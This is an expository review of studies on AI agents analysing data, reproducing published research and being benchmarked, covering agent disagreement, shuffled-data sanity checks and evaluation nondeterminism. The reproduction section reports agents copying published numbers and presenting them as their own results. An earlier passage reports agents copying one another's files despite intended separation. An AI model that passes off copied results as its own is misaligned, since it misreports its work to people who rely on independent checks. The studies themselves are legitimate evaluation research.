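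The split over market efficiency is different because some of it probably comes from weaker analyses. In an efficient market, one price movement doesn't predict the next, so many agents measured the correlation between successive movements. If that correlation goes from −0.05 to −0.10, its value falls but its distance from zero grows. Agents that tracked the value typically found a fall of 0.6% a year, while agents that tracked the distance typically found a rise of 1.6%. Gao and Xiao treat both measures as acceptable, but tracking the distance seems better because efficiency depends on how close the correlation is to zero.

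The agents also tried fewer methods than the human teams. All 150 agents fitted a trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams calculated relative changes instead. Gao and Xiao's instructions may have encouraged trend lines, but either way, the spread among the agents is probably too small to represent all the reasonable analyses.

### Agreement by imitation

Next, two AI reviewers criticised each report, and the agents revised their work. The agents changed their measure in 42% of cases, but the spread of estimates changed by less than 11% for every property. Estimates moved away from the middle more often (36% of the time) than towards it (28%).

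Finally, each agent saw the five reports that the AI reviewers had rated highest. The spread then shrank by 80% to 99% among agents that settled on the same kind of measure. The overall spread shrank for some properties and grew for others, because agents also switched from one kind of measure to another.

For market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used correlations switched to the measure used in the top-rated reports. All the agents running on Claude Opus had used that measure from the start. It may be better, in which case switching was sensible. The switches for trading volume are harder to defend. 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If one measure had been clearly better, most of the switches should have gone in one direction.

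Gao and Xiao conclude from the pattern of switches that the agents were largely imitating the reports. They didn't test the agents' reasons directly, but in early trials without strict separation, the agents had found one another's files and copied from them.

Agreement is much stronger evidence when analysts reach it separately. Suppose five analysts answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If they work independently and all five agree, the probability that they are right is:

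0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) ≈ 0.99

If one AI analyst is right 70% of the time and four others copy it, all five will always agree, but they will still be right only 70% of the time. Their matching reports would look the same as matching reports from five analysts who worked independently.

AI analysts can also share a habit without seeing one another's work. Gao and Xiao gave the original task to 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. The middle half of their estimates spanned only 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. Someone who had used only Codex would have thought the analyst's choices hardly mattered. For the quoted spread, where it was clearer what to measure, the Codex and Claude agents had the same median estimate, a fall of 6.2% a year.

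### Choices that nobody listed

To find out why analysts disagree, researchers usually sort the analysts' choices into categories. Bertran and colleagues used 21 categories, but a third of the 1,120 choices they extracted from one set of referee analyses didn't fit any of them.

In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) built a list of decisions from the analyses themselves. Their system uses language models to read each script, pick out the lines that contain a decision, and group decisions that would have the same effect. It treats two decisions as alternatives only if one analyst couldn't sensibly do both in the same script. For example, an analyst can't both drop the players with no skin-tone rating and fill in their ratings, but can do either and also adjust for a player's position.

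They applied the system to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' AI analyses and to scripts from 19 of the human teams. It found 317 choices with 777 options. These included at least ten of the eleven main decisions in Bertran and colleagues' codebook. But the codebook lacked 60% of the most common choices, including several that more than half of the analysts had faced.

Many choices were also missing from the analysts' reports. From the text alone, Balaji and colleagues could recover only about 64% of the AI analysts' decisions and 53% of the human teams'. They estimate that 7% to 9% of decisions appeared only in the code, but this figure roughly doubled when they used a different model to read the analyses. A manager who wants to know what an AI analyst did with the 200 patients without follow-up records should therefore read the code as well as the report.

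Even this long list explains only part of the disagreement. Balaji and colleagues used 36 of the choices to predict the AI analysts' results. On analyses not used to fit the model, the choices accounted for about 29% of the variation in whether an analyst supported the hypothesis and 8% in the size of the effect. The method for estimating standard errors contributed most to predicting whether an analyst supported the hypothesis, which makes sense because it can determine whether an estimate is statistically significant.

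The count of 317 is unstable. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the last grouping step on the same input, they got between about 281 and 317 choices. The common choices were much more reliable, since all 40 that appeared in more than ten analyses came up again when the researchers rebuilt the list from scratch. All the AI analyses came from one model and one dataset, so other questions could produce very different lists.

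A fixed list of choices makes results easy to compare. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave its agents seven kinds of choice to vary, according to Balaji and colleagues. It proposes using such agents to reanalyse published studies, so that readers could compare what the literature reports with what other reasonable analyses would have found. But seven kinds would miss many of the choices that Balaji and colleagues found, so the comparison would make the published results look more robust than they are.

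### Does the conclusion come from the data?

An AI analyst that answered "yes" to every question would be perfectly stable, but its answers wouldn't depend on the data. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026), which Yu co-wrote, tests for this sort of problem by comparing an agent's answers on real data with its answers on data that contain no relationships.

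The user supplies a dataset and a yes-or-no question. The agent analyses the data and answers on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). Then a program shuffles every column separately and the agent analyses the shuffled version. In the phone-call study, the shuffled file would still contain 1,000 calls and 270 readmissions, but pair them at random. About 13.5% of patients would be readmitted with or without a call, so an agent that still reported a benefit would be wrong.

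Rewolinski and colleagues also test five smaller changes on both the real and the shuffled data. They add irrelevant columns, replace the column names with labels such as "feature1", swap the names between columns, or begin the question by insisting either that the answer is yes or that it is no. They say that none of this should affect an experienced analyst, though swapped names could mislead a person too. With each change, the agent runs 20 times on the real data and 20 times on the shuffled data, which gives 100 answers for each.

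The "Yes check" tests whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. It draws 10,000 bootstrap samples of the answers and passes if fewer than 5% of them have an average of 50 or less.

The "Overlap check" measures how similar the two sets of answers are. It smooths each set into a curve, *f*, with a total area of 1, and calculates the area that lies under both curves:

overlap = ∫ min(*f*_real(x), *f*_shuffled(x)) dx

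Suppose that 10% of the answers on real data are low, 30% are in the middle and 60% are high, while the shares on shuffled data are 70%, 20% and 10%. Adding the smaller share from each range gives 10% + 20% + 10%, an overlap of 0.4. The check passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

The researchers first tried this on artificial outcomes in which they controlled the strength of the relationship. As the relationship became stronger, the agent's answers generally became more positive and overlapped less with its answers on shuffled data. Then they ran the checks on 11 real datasets, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check. These are some of the results:

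| Question | Average answer, shuffled data | Average answer, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do students give better-looking teachers higher ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | Neither |
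| Does children's reliance on social information vary with culture and age? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Neither |

The checks only test whether a "yes" can be trusted, so the agent can fail both without having done badly. On the hurricane data, it usually answered "no", which may well be correct, since other researchers have disputed the original finding. The checks are most clearly useful to someone who runs the agent once, because at least one run produced a "yes" on each of the 11 datasets.

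In the schools test, the agent apparently responded to a real pattern in the data but did not interpret it consistently. Its average answer was 39 points higher on the real data than on the shuffled data, a bigger difference than for the mortgage data, which passed. The schools data failed because the answers on the real data varied so much, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Rewolinski and colleagues interpret the failure differently, as a warning that the agent's positive conclusion may not come from the data. The results also depend on the cutoff, since schools would have passed at 0.3 and mortgages would have failed at 0.1.

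For eight of the 11 datasets, five to ten runs were usually enough to get the same classification as 100 runs. But the mortgage result didn't settle until about 100 runs, and the schools result needed at least 50. A user can't know beforehand how many runs their question will need.

### How the agents went wrong

Some answers on shuffled data were clear mistakes. One question was whether having children makes people less likely to have affairs. In the shuffled data, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had an affair, and the two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87. These results are consistent with no relationship, but the agent wrote that the data provided evidence of one and answered 80. In other runs, the agent tried several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value.

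The researchers also used a different agent system to see which steps varied most. The choice of main variables varied least, because the question usually determined it. The choice of model varied more, and the final conclusion varied most. Even an exact question doesn't guarantee a consistent conclusion, because the agent still has to weigh conflicting results.

Asking an agent how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent review each analysis and predict how many of 100 similar analyses would give a more positive answer. Its predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.34 on the real data and only 0.18 on the shuffled data, where a warning would have been most useful.

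People also vary. Three data scientists rated the 29 human reports from the referee study on the same scale, and 76% counted as a "yes", compared with 86% of the agent's runs. The human answers were spread fairly evenly, while the agent's formed two clusters, around 40 and 70.

### What the checks can miss

Rewolinski and colleagues mainly tested one agent and one way of removing the signal. The datasets are well known, so the published findings may have been in the agent's training data. Newer models may misread p-values less often, but finding out would require repeating the tests.

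Shuffling every column separately also produces unrealistic data, which might include a three-year-old patient with a pension. An agent could notice this and become more cautious than it would be with realistic data, which would make its answers on the real data look better by comparison. In the phone-call study, shuffling only the readmissions column would be more realistic because it would keep each patient's age, diagnosis and treatment together. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest looking for changes to the data like this one in future work.

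A relationship can also be real but too weak to matter. In a further test, the researchers compared the agent's answers on each dataset with its answers on data in which the predictors explained 1% of the variation in the outcome. The referee and mortgage datasets no longer passed, because the agent usually answered yes even when the effect was this small. A hospital manager could likewise compare the real records with artificial ones in which the calls have the smallest benefit that would justify their cost.

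Neither check can detect a hidden confounder. In the invented study of walking and recovery, healthier patients walked more and recovered better. Shuffling the records would destroy that pattern, so a good agent would answer yes on the real data and no on the shuffled data, passing both checks even though walking made no difference.

### Is it enough to ask several systems?

Rewolinski and Yu give simpler advice for people who use chatbots or coding assistants during an analysis. They recommend rewording a prompt, without changing its meaning, to see whether the answer changes. They also suggest giving the same prompt to several systems, such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and checking the answers against reliable outside sources. Analysts should verify any code an AI system writes for them. Rewolinski and Yu expect some of their specific recommendations to become outdated quickly as the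 systems improve.

Rewording a prompt checks whether a chatbot's answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. In *Probing the Stochastic Machine*, Zheng (2026) gives an example for statistics students, who repeatedly ask a chatbot for 30 random digits and count the results. Some digits, such as 7, come up too often, and the same digit seldom appears twice in a row. The students could find this pattern every time they asked, but the digits still wouldn't be random. Zheng describes a similar worry about judges who ask a chatbot for the ordinary meaning of a legal term. The chatbot might consistently describe how the words appear in its training text, which isn't necessarily what the law means by them.

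Asking a different company's system should help more, but only if the systems make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both answered wrongly. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of such questions, although neither company had publicly described a connection between the models. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors, so choosing the most accurate systems doesn't necessarily make their errors more independent.

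*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair, since a user may not know in advance which model is best, and the vote included weaker models. But the vote should have done much better if the models' errors had been independent.

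Two models may give the same wrong answer because they share training data or methods, or because the question has a tempting wrong answer that would fool almost anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each pair of models with the others. Each model answers difficult science questions five times, so two models produce 25 pairs of answers per question. If at least one answer is wrong in 15 of those pairs, and both models give the same wrong answer in six, the score is 6/15, or 0.4. The study compares such scores with a baseline that reflects how often the remaining models choose the same wrong answer as one another on each question. A score well above the baseline suggests that the two models have something in common beyond falling for the same tempting answers.

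For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. If the three have errors of similar size that average out to zero, the typical error of their combined forecast, as a fraction of the error of one model, is:

√((1 + 2 × correlation) / 3)

When the errors of three AI models have a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, and a correlation of 0.2 would give a reduction of 32%. But the human figures come from earlier research, which may have used different questions. The questions affect the correlation because when something very unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster will have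 been wrong in the same direction.

None of these studies measured errors in data analysis. Gao and Xiao's comparison of Claude and Codex comes closest. In that comparison, a second company's system was useful because Claude would have shown a Codex user that volume could be measured in dollars. Disagreement between two systems reveals a choice or a mistake to investigate, but agreement is less informative because both may have the same habit.

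Checking outside sources, as Rewolinski and Yu advise, can catch errors that all the systems share. It can also supply facts that the data don't contain, such as what happened to the 200 patients with no follow-up.

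## Can AI systems check published research?

AI agents can check published research by rerunning the original analysis, testing whether the conclusion is robust, or forecasting whether the finding would replicate on new data. Agents now rerun most papers' analyses successfully if the authors have shared complete files. They can also run hundreds of alternative analyses of a paper for less than $100, but the result depends heavily on which alternatives they accept as valid. How well they forecast replications is still unclear.

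### Rerunning a paper from its code

Xu and Yang (*Scaling Reproducibility*, 2026) sampled 384 quantitative papers that three leading political science journals published between 2010 and 2025, and used an AI system to rerun their analyses. Within the system, Claude interprets error messages and chooses repairs, but ordinary statistical code does all the calculations. The system then rounds every regression coefficient to the number of decimals printed in the paper and checks whether it exactly matches the published value.

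For 109 of the papers, the authors had posted no files, and another 24 relied on restricted data. Of the remaining 251 papers, 237 (94%) were fully reproducible, meaning that every coefficient in the main regression tables matched. In a typical failure, the system took under four minutes to match 31 of the 35 coefficients in a paper on vote buying in Colombia, but the other four depended on survey data that the public files didn't include.

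The system might do worse on papers from another field, because the researchers added a rule to the next version whenever the system ran into a new kind of failure. The 94% also covers only coefficients. Xu and Yang didn't compare standard errors, which determine whether a result is statistically significant.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tested two agents on 54 papers whose code had given identical results in three manual runs. Claude Code got 93% of the individual results right, and every result in 78% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex got 62% of the individual results right, and every result in 36% of the papers. Codex often stopped when a package was missing or a script referred to a folder on the author's computer, problems that Claude Code always solved. Newer models have since replaced both of those tested.

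AI agents have quickly become better at reproducing published results. In 2024, the best agent solved 19% of the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, a new set of reproduction tasks from three fields. In 2026, Claude Code and Codex both got perfect scores on its 28 social science papers. When researchers removed titles and authors' names, the scores fell to 89% and 76.5% of tasks, which suggests that the agents had partly relied on finding or remembering the published results.

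Agents can also repair code that no longer runs. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) made 130 broken versions of five studies, with faults ranging from wrong file paths to missing blocks of analysis. Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-Coder, restored the original output in 96% of the easiest cases and 82% of the hardest. The same model restored only about 54% in each group when it couldn't explore the files itself and had up to five attempts to return a corrected script.

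Shah and colleagues knew the correct output because they had broken the code themselves. Someone repairing a real paper has only the published numbers to compare with. If an agent replaces a missing block of code and revises it until the output matches those numbers, the resulting analysis may still differ from the original.

Messy files are a problem outside social science too. In *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026), an agent rebuilt networking experiments and a molecular simulation. In a genomics project, it needed no help to reproduce the stages that formal workflow software managed, but an expert had to explain how the loose scripts fitted together. The researchers concluded that better-organised files would have helped more than a better model.

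### When the agent can see the answer

The 54-paper test included ten tasks that nobody could complete because data or code was missing. When the agents had only the available data and code, both correctly reported every time that the task couldn't be completed. When they could also read the published paper, Claude Code did so in 63% of attempts and Codex in 90%. In the other attempts, they tended to copy the number from the paper and present it as their own result.

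The researchers then told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and choose results close to the published ones. Codex fell to 60%, but Claude Code scored 70%, slightly better than without the instruction. This suggests that Claude Code's lower score came from seeing the paper, not from the wording of the request. The percentages are rough because there were only ten tasks, with three runs of each. Still, a journal that wants an independent check should keep the published results away from the agent.

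*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) withheld the published results from AI agents after agents in early trials had often copied them. The study used 48 papers in economics and political science that people had already reproduced. A language model described each paper's methods without any findings, and the agents had to write new code from that description, the data and blank copies of the tables.

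The best agent's coefficients had the same sign as the originals 91% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". More than 80% differed from the original coefficient by less than 1.96 of its standard errors. But these figures leave out the 14% of coefficients that the agent failed to produce. Counting those, it got the right sign only about 78% of the time. Kohler and colleagues also ran two agents three times on the same papers, and the coefficients differed by more than 1.96 standard errors in 25% to 32% of the comparisons between runs.

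Mismatches most often occurred because the paper didn't describe its analysis fully. For example, one paper didn't explain how its data recorded political parties, so one agent guessed that the value 100 meant Democrats and another correctly guessed 200. An AI system assigned the causes of the mismatches, and human checkers confirmed only 33 of 49 of its labels, so the ranking of causes is uncertain. Still, this kind of check can expose gaps in a methods section that rerunning the original code wouldn't reveal.

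*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) gives one reason why agents struggle to fill in details that a paper leaves out. Developers have trained them heavily on closed problems with exact specifications, but rebuilding a study requires open-ended exploration to infer the missing details.

### Agreement with the original paper

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the claim, the paper and a dataset for each of 180 SCORE studies, and had it run each analysis five times. Among the 169 studies with a usable estimate, it reached the original conclusion in 80%, but its average effect was within 0.05 of the original Cohen's *d* in only 24%. For some studies the original data weren't available, so the model received data from a replication instead, and agreement was lower for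 those studies.

For 82 of the studies, SCORE's volunteers had also done reanalyses.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human reanalysts |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with the same conclusion as the original | 95% | 83% |
| Studies with an average effect within 0.05 of the original | 40% | 28% |

This doesn't show that Claude was more accurate. Holtdirk and colleagues point out that the people were free to use their own approaches, and that Claude may have stayed closer to the paper.

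Claude did about as well without the methods section, and only slightly worse with just the abstract, so it wasn't simply following the paper's instructions. But it still had the claim in both conditions. A good further test would be to shuffle the data, as Rewolinski and colleagues did with their agent, and see how often Claude still confirmed the published finding.

Reproducing a published number is also a different skill from finding a mistake in it. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from 2024 with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results, and teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced 91%. Teams in which ChatGPT led the work with little human help reproduced 37%, a figure that is now out of date.

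The trial's result on errors may have held up better. Teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors than teams using ChatGPT. The newer studies don't settle whether this is still true, because they mostly score agents on matching known results. This gap is serious because published code often contains errors that a successful rerun repeats. Researchers could test this by planting mistakes in code that still runs and counting how many the agents find.

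### Testing a published conclusion

After their 150 agents disagreed about the stock market, Gao and Xiao built a system that runs a multiverse analysis of a published paper. An agent first reproduces the main estimate, and a person reviews the choice of which estimate counts as the main one. The work then passes through four more agents:

1. A listing agent reads the paper's design, data and code and proposes alternatives to the authors' choices, between 138 and 266 options per paper.
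2. A validating agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid and removes the invalid ones. It also chooses how to calculate statistical significance, before there are any estimates to look at.
3. A programming agent writes a script that runs combinations of the most important remaining options.
4. A reviewing agent compares the script with the approved list and the data. Nobody reads the results until the programming agent has fixed every serious error.

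The reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to stop the work and about 40 other major ones. In one case, the programming agent had written a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one, but had let the real effect leak into it. The script would have run normally and produced plausible numbers.

Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a leading management journal, anonymized as papers A to J. Each assessment cost between $28 and $96 and typically took about three hours of agent time. The system reproduced the main estimates of all ten papers, but Gao and Xiao had selected papers whose files made this possible, so the result isn't a success rate. Still, none of the later disagreement came from a failed rerun.

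The system produced 1,755 new estimates in total. A conclusion survives in a specification if the effect has the same direction as in the published paper and is statistically significant at the 5% level. For papers D and F, which each had two sets of results, the table gives the stronger set.

| Paper | Specifications with the published direction | Specifications in which the conclusion survived |
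|---|---|---|
| D | 99% | 78% |
| F | 100% | 67% |
| J | 93% | 47% |
| A | 100% | 30% |
| G | 95% | 17% |
| I | 64% | 10% |
| B | 72% | 9% |
| C | 95% | 3% |
| H | 77% | 0% |
| E | 22% | 0% |

These ten papers are the clearest example so far of findings that are computationally reproducible but often not robust. Only five were chosen at random, so the sample can't show how common the problem is.

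In paper C, the disagreement is mostly about uncertainty. The policy applied to whole areas, but paper C calculated its standard errors as if smaller units within each area had received it separately. The same problem would arise in the phone-call study if the hospital had chosen 20 wards and phoned everyone from ten of them. Patients on a ward share doctors and nurses, so 2,000 patients would provide much less information than 2,000 people assigned individually. When the agents corrected the standard errors, the p-value of the paper's own estimate rose from below 0.001 to 0.15. The median effect across the specifications was about 1.2 times the published size.

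For paper A, all 216 specifications showed an effect in the published direction, but it was typically about half the published size. The validating agent had rejected the paper's control variables because several were measured after the policy took effect, when the policy could already have changed them.

A low survival rate can make a finding look more fragile than it is. Suppose a published estimate is 2.0 standard errors from zero, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. If reasonable changes to the analysis nudge it up or down at random, nearly half the specifications will lose significance even though the estimate has hardly moved.

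A high survival rate can mislead too. Paper J ranked third of the ten papers by this measure, with its conclusion surviving in 91 of 192 specifications. But 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the action that was supposed to cause it, so the groups probably differed from the start.

The system also checked the authors' statements about their choices against their data. In five of the ten papers, it found that the data didn't support an explicit reassurance from the authors. One paper stated that calculating standard errors for whole areas made no difference, but all its main results lost significance when the agents did so. This check may be the most useful part of the assessment for a journal, because an editor can ask the authors about a specific sentence.

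### Who checks the validating agent?

The survival rates depend on the validating agent's judgment. In paper H, the treatment was assigned at random, so the agent chose a significance test that repeats the random assignment many times to see how often chance alone produces such a large effect. None of the 180 specifications passed. Gao and Xiao repeated the assessment with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company. That model chose another accepted test, and 38% passed, though neither model made an arithmetic mistake.

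For paper I, the survival rate was 10% in the original assessment and 46% in the repeat. GPT-5.6 Sol had never suggested adjusting for an earlier difference in trends between the groups, so its validating agent could not assess that option. In every such case that Gao and Xiao saw, the omission made the paper look more robust. They recommend combining lists of options from several models.

The two assessments gave the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. They agreed on 66% of the 334 options that could be matched, and agreed more often about statistical methods than about what to measure and whom to include. For four papers, Gao and Xiao consulted a third model, which twice endorsed none of the available ways of calculating the main p-value.

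Models can share mistakes, so the six matching verdicts don't prove that the validating agents were right. The four disagreements are easier to use because an expert would know what to examine. Three came from the choice of significance test and one from the missing adjustment.

Researchers could test a validating agent on simulated data, where they know the true effect. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation, for example, a good validator should not adjust for fatigue, because depression causes it. Researchers would need new simulations, since that one may be in a model's training data. Gao and Xiao also call for a benchmark that includes robust findings, null results and papers with deliberate flaws, and they admit they don't know their system's false-alarm rate.

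Even a validator that did well on simulations couldn't settle a dispute among experts about what causes what. Gao and Xiao therefore want authors to see an assessment and reply before anyone publishes it, and they don't want editors to use it as an automatic verdict.

They also suggest that authors run the system on their own papers before submission. That could improve many papers, but an author who tried two models on paper H would be tempted to report the 38% and omit the zero. Russell Poldrack, a Stanford psychologist, describes a related danger in an interview with Itoi (2026), *What Does AI Mean for Reproducible Science?* He says developers train AI systems to give people answers they like, whereas scientists need systems that prioritize correct answers. A journal could reduce both risks by choosing the models itself and publishing every assessment.

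### Forecasting replications

SCORE tested forecasts by people and by machines. The human forecasts came from two projects. In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim in a structured way before judging it, and in Replication Markets, people traded on whether claims would replicate. Mody and colleagues found these human forecasts to be right about 76% and 78% of the time.

Rajtmajer and colleagues tested three automated methods for SCORE, including a market where bots traded. According to the Center for Open Science, none was consistently effective at predicting which claims would replicate, which casts some doubt on earlier reports that machines could do this well.

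The human forecasts would be useful for screening. Suppose 50 of 100 claims would replicate and 50 wouldn't, and a forecaster is right about 77% of each group. The forecaster will pick about 50 claims as likely to replicate, and about 38 of them will, compared with about 25 of 50 claims chosen at random. But the forecaster will also reject about 12 claims that would have replicated. These may include some of the most surprising ones, because people judge claims partly by how plausible they sound.

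SCORE began in 2019, so the results of its automated methods are probably a poor guide to what current language models can do. AI forecasts have improved a lot since then. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a report by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI models have probably caught up with the best human forecasters on a general set of questions. It also cites a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, who found that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. That task is close to forecasting replications, since a prediction that a treatment will have no effect is a reason to doubt a paper that reports a large one.

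*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites work in which combined forecasts from several language models matched or approached those of human crowds in accuracy. This does not show that current models would beat SCORE's human forecasters at SCORE's task.

A simpler statistical method may also do well. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) estimates a finding's chance of replicating with a measure called predictive power, and compares it with prediction market prices for 70 studies. Both predicted the outcomes well. Predictive power was also almost perfectly calibrated, so about 30% of the findings it gave a 30% chance did replicate. But a perfectly calibrated forecast can still fail to separate the findings that will replicate from those that won't. For example, if 30% of all findings replicate, a forecaster who gives every finding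 a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated.

To test current models fairly, researchers would have to record the models' forecasts before the replications finish. SCORE's results have been public since April 2026, so a newer model may reproduce them from its training data instead of predicting them. Journals could run such a test routinely by collecting a model's forecasts and then paying for replications of some claims it rates as likely to replicate and some it rates as unlikely to. If they used the forecasts to reject papers instead, few people would try to replicate the rejected findings, and the journals wouldn't learn how often the model had been wrong.

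## Are the test scores of AI systems reproducible?

Many people use benchmark scores to choose an AI system for analysing data or checking papers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If a company uses a benchmark to claim that model A is better than model B at research tasks, other people can rerun it to see whether they get the same scores. They can also test whether model A stays ahead with new questions, different wording, another grader or different software around the models. Scores on a large benchmark often differ by a few points between reruns, but changing the software around the models can remove a 30-point lead.

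### A lead that depended on the software

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open models on 500 real programming problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model inside two agent programs, which pass the model's commands to a computer and return the results. They also used two settings for randomness and repeated everything ten times, which made 60,000 attempts. These are the average scores of two of the models at their recommended settings:

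| Model | With nano-agent | With R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

Devstral-2 solves twice as many problems as DeepSWE-preview when both use nano-agent, but the two models are practically tied when they use R2E-Gym. Both agent programs are defensible choices. Bjarnason and colleagues wrote nano-agent themselves, so no model could have practised with it, whereas DeepSWE-preview's developers trained it with R2E-Gym. Repeating the test with only one program would have given a precise answer that depended on the judgment call of which one to use.

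### Why the same test gives different scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer.

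In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same question, even at a temperature of zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that an open model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

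The differences come from rounding, which depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the main cause of changes in that order is usually the number of users' requests that a server processes together in a batch, not the parallel processors that people often blame. The calculation is repeatable for a given batch, but a user can't control how many other people are sending requests.

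When the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running language models. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes batching as a problem for evaluations.

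A rounding difference changes the text only if two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but in another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The researchers ran four models at a temperature of zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On AIME'24, a mathematics test with 30 questions, one model's scores had a standard deviation of 9 points, or between two and three questions. On a test with 500 questions, it was 1 point. The variation on AIME'24 disappeared when they stored numbers with 32 bits instead of 16.

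Small differences can grow when an agent works through many steps. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' examples, two runs at a temperature of zero were identical for 93 tokens before their wording diverged. In one run, the agent then searched a single file and put new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and solved the problem.

Setting the temperature to zero lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score with nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%, and the scores still varied from run to run. A tester who chose this setting for reproducibility could therefore be measuring a weaker system than the one people use.

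The company that owns a closed model controls the computers and the software, so it can change the model without changing its name, or withdraw it. Nobody outside the company can then repeat the test. Raff and colleagues use "maintainability" for the broader problem of running the same AI system as people, code and data change.

Exact version names help a little, because "GPT-4" alone could refer to any of several models. Saved answers help more, because other people can grade them again even if the model no longer exists. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday encounters between people and robots, used an AI grader to score 273 recorded episodes from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a second time, and every outcome was the same.

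### How many runs are enough?

Across Bjarnason and colleagues' 12 setups, the gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. If a developer runs an old and a new agent once each and reports an improvement of two points, it could easily be luck. The number of runs that each agent needs is roughly:

runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation between runs / difference to detect)²

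The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs 9 runs to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference.

An agent's score depends partly on which tasks were chosen for the test. If an agent solves about 60% of 500 tasks, its score would typically change by around two points on another 500 tasks of the same kind. Repeating the original 500 can't reduce this uncertainty, though a bootstrap of the tasks can estimate it. Comparing two agents on the same tasks usually cancels part of this uncertainty, because agents tend to fail many of the same ones.

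The problem is much worse with small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested models that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Each model was run ten times on AIME'24, where each question is worth 3.3 points, and on AIME'25. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between runs for the original model and three models developed from it.

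| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| Original (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

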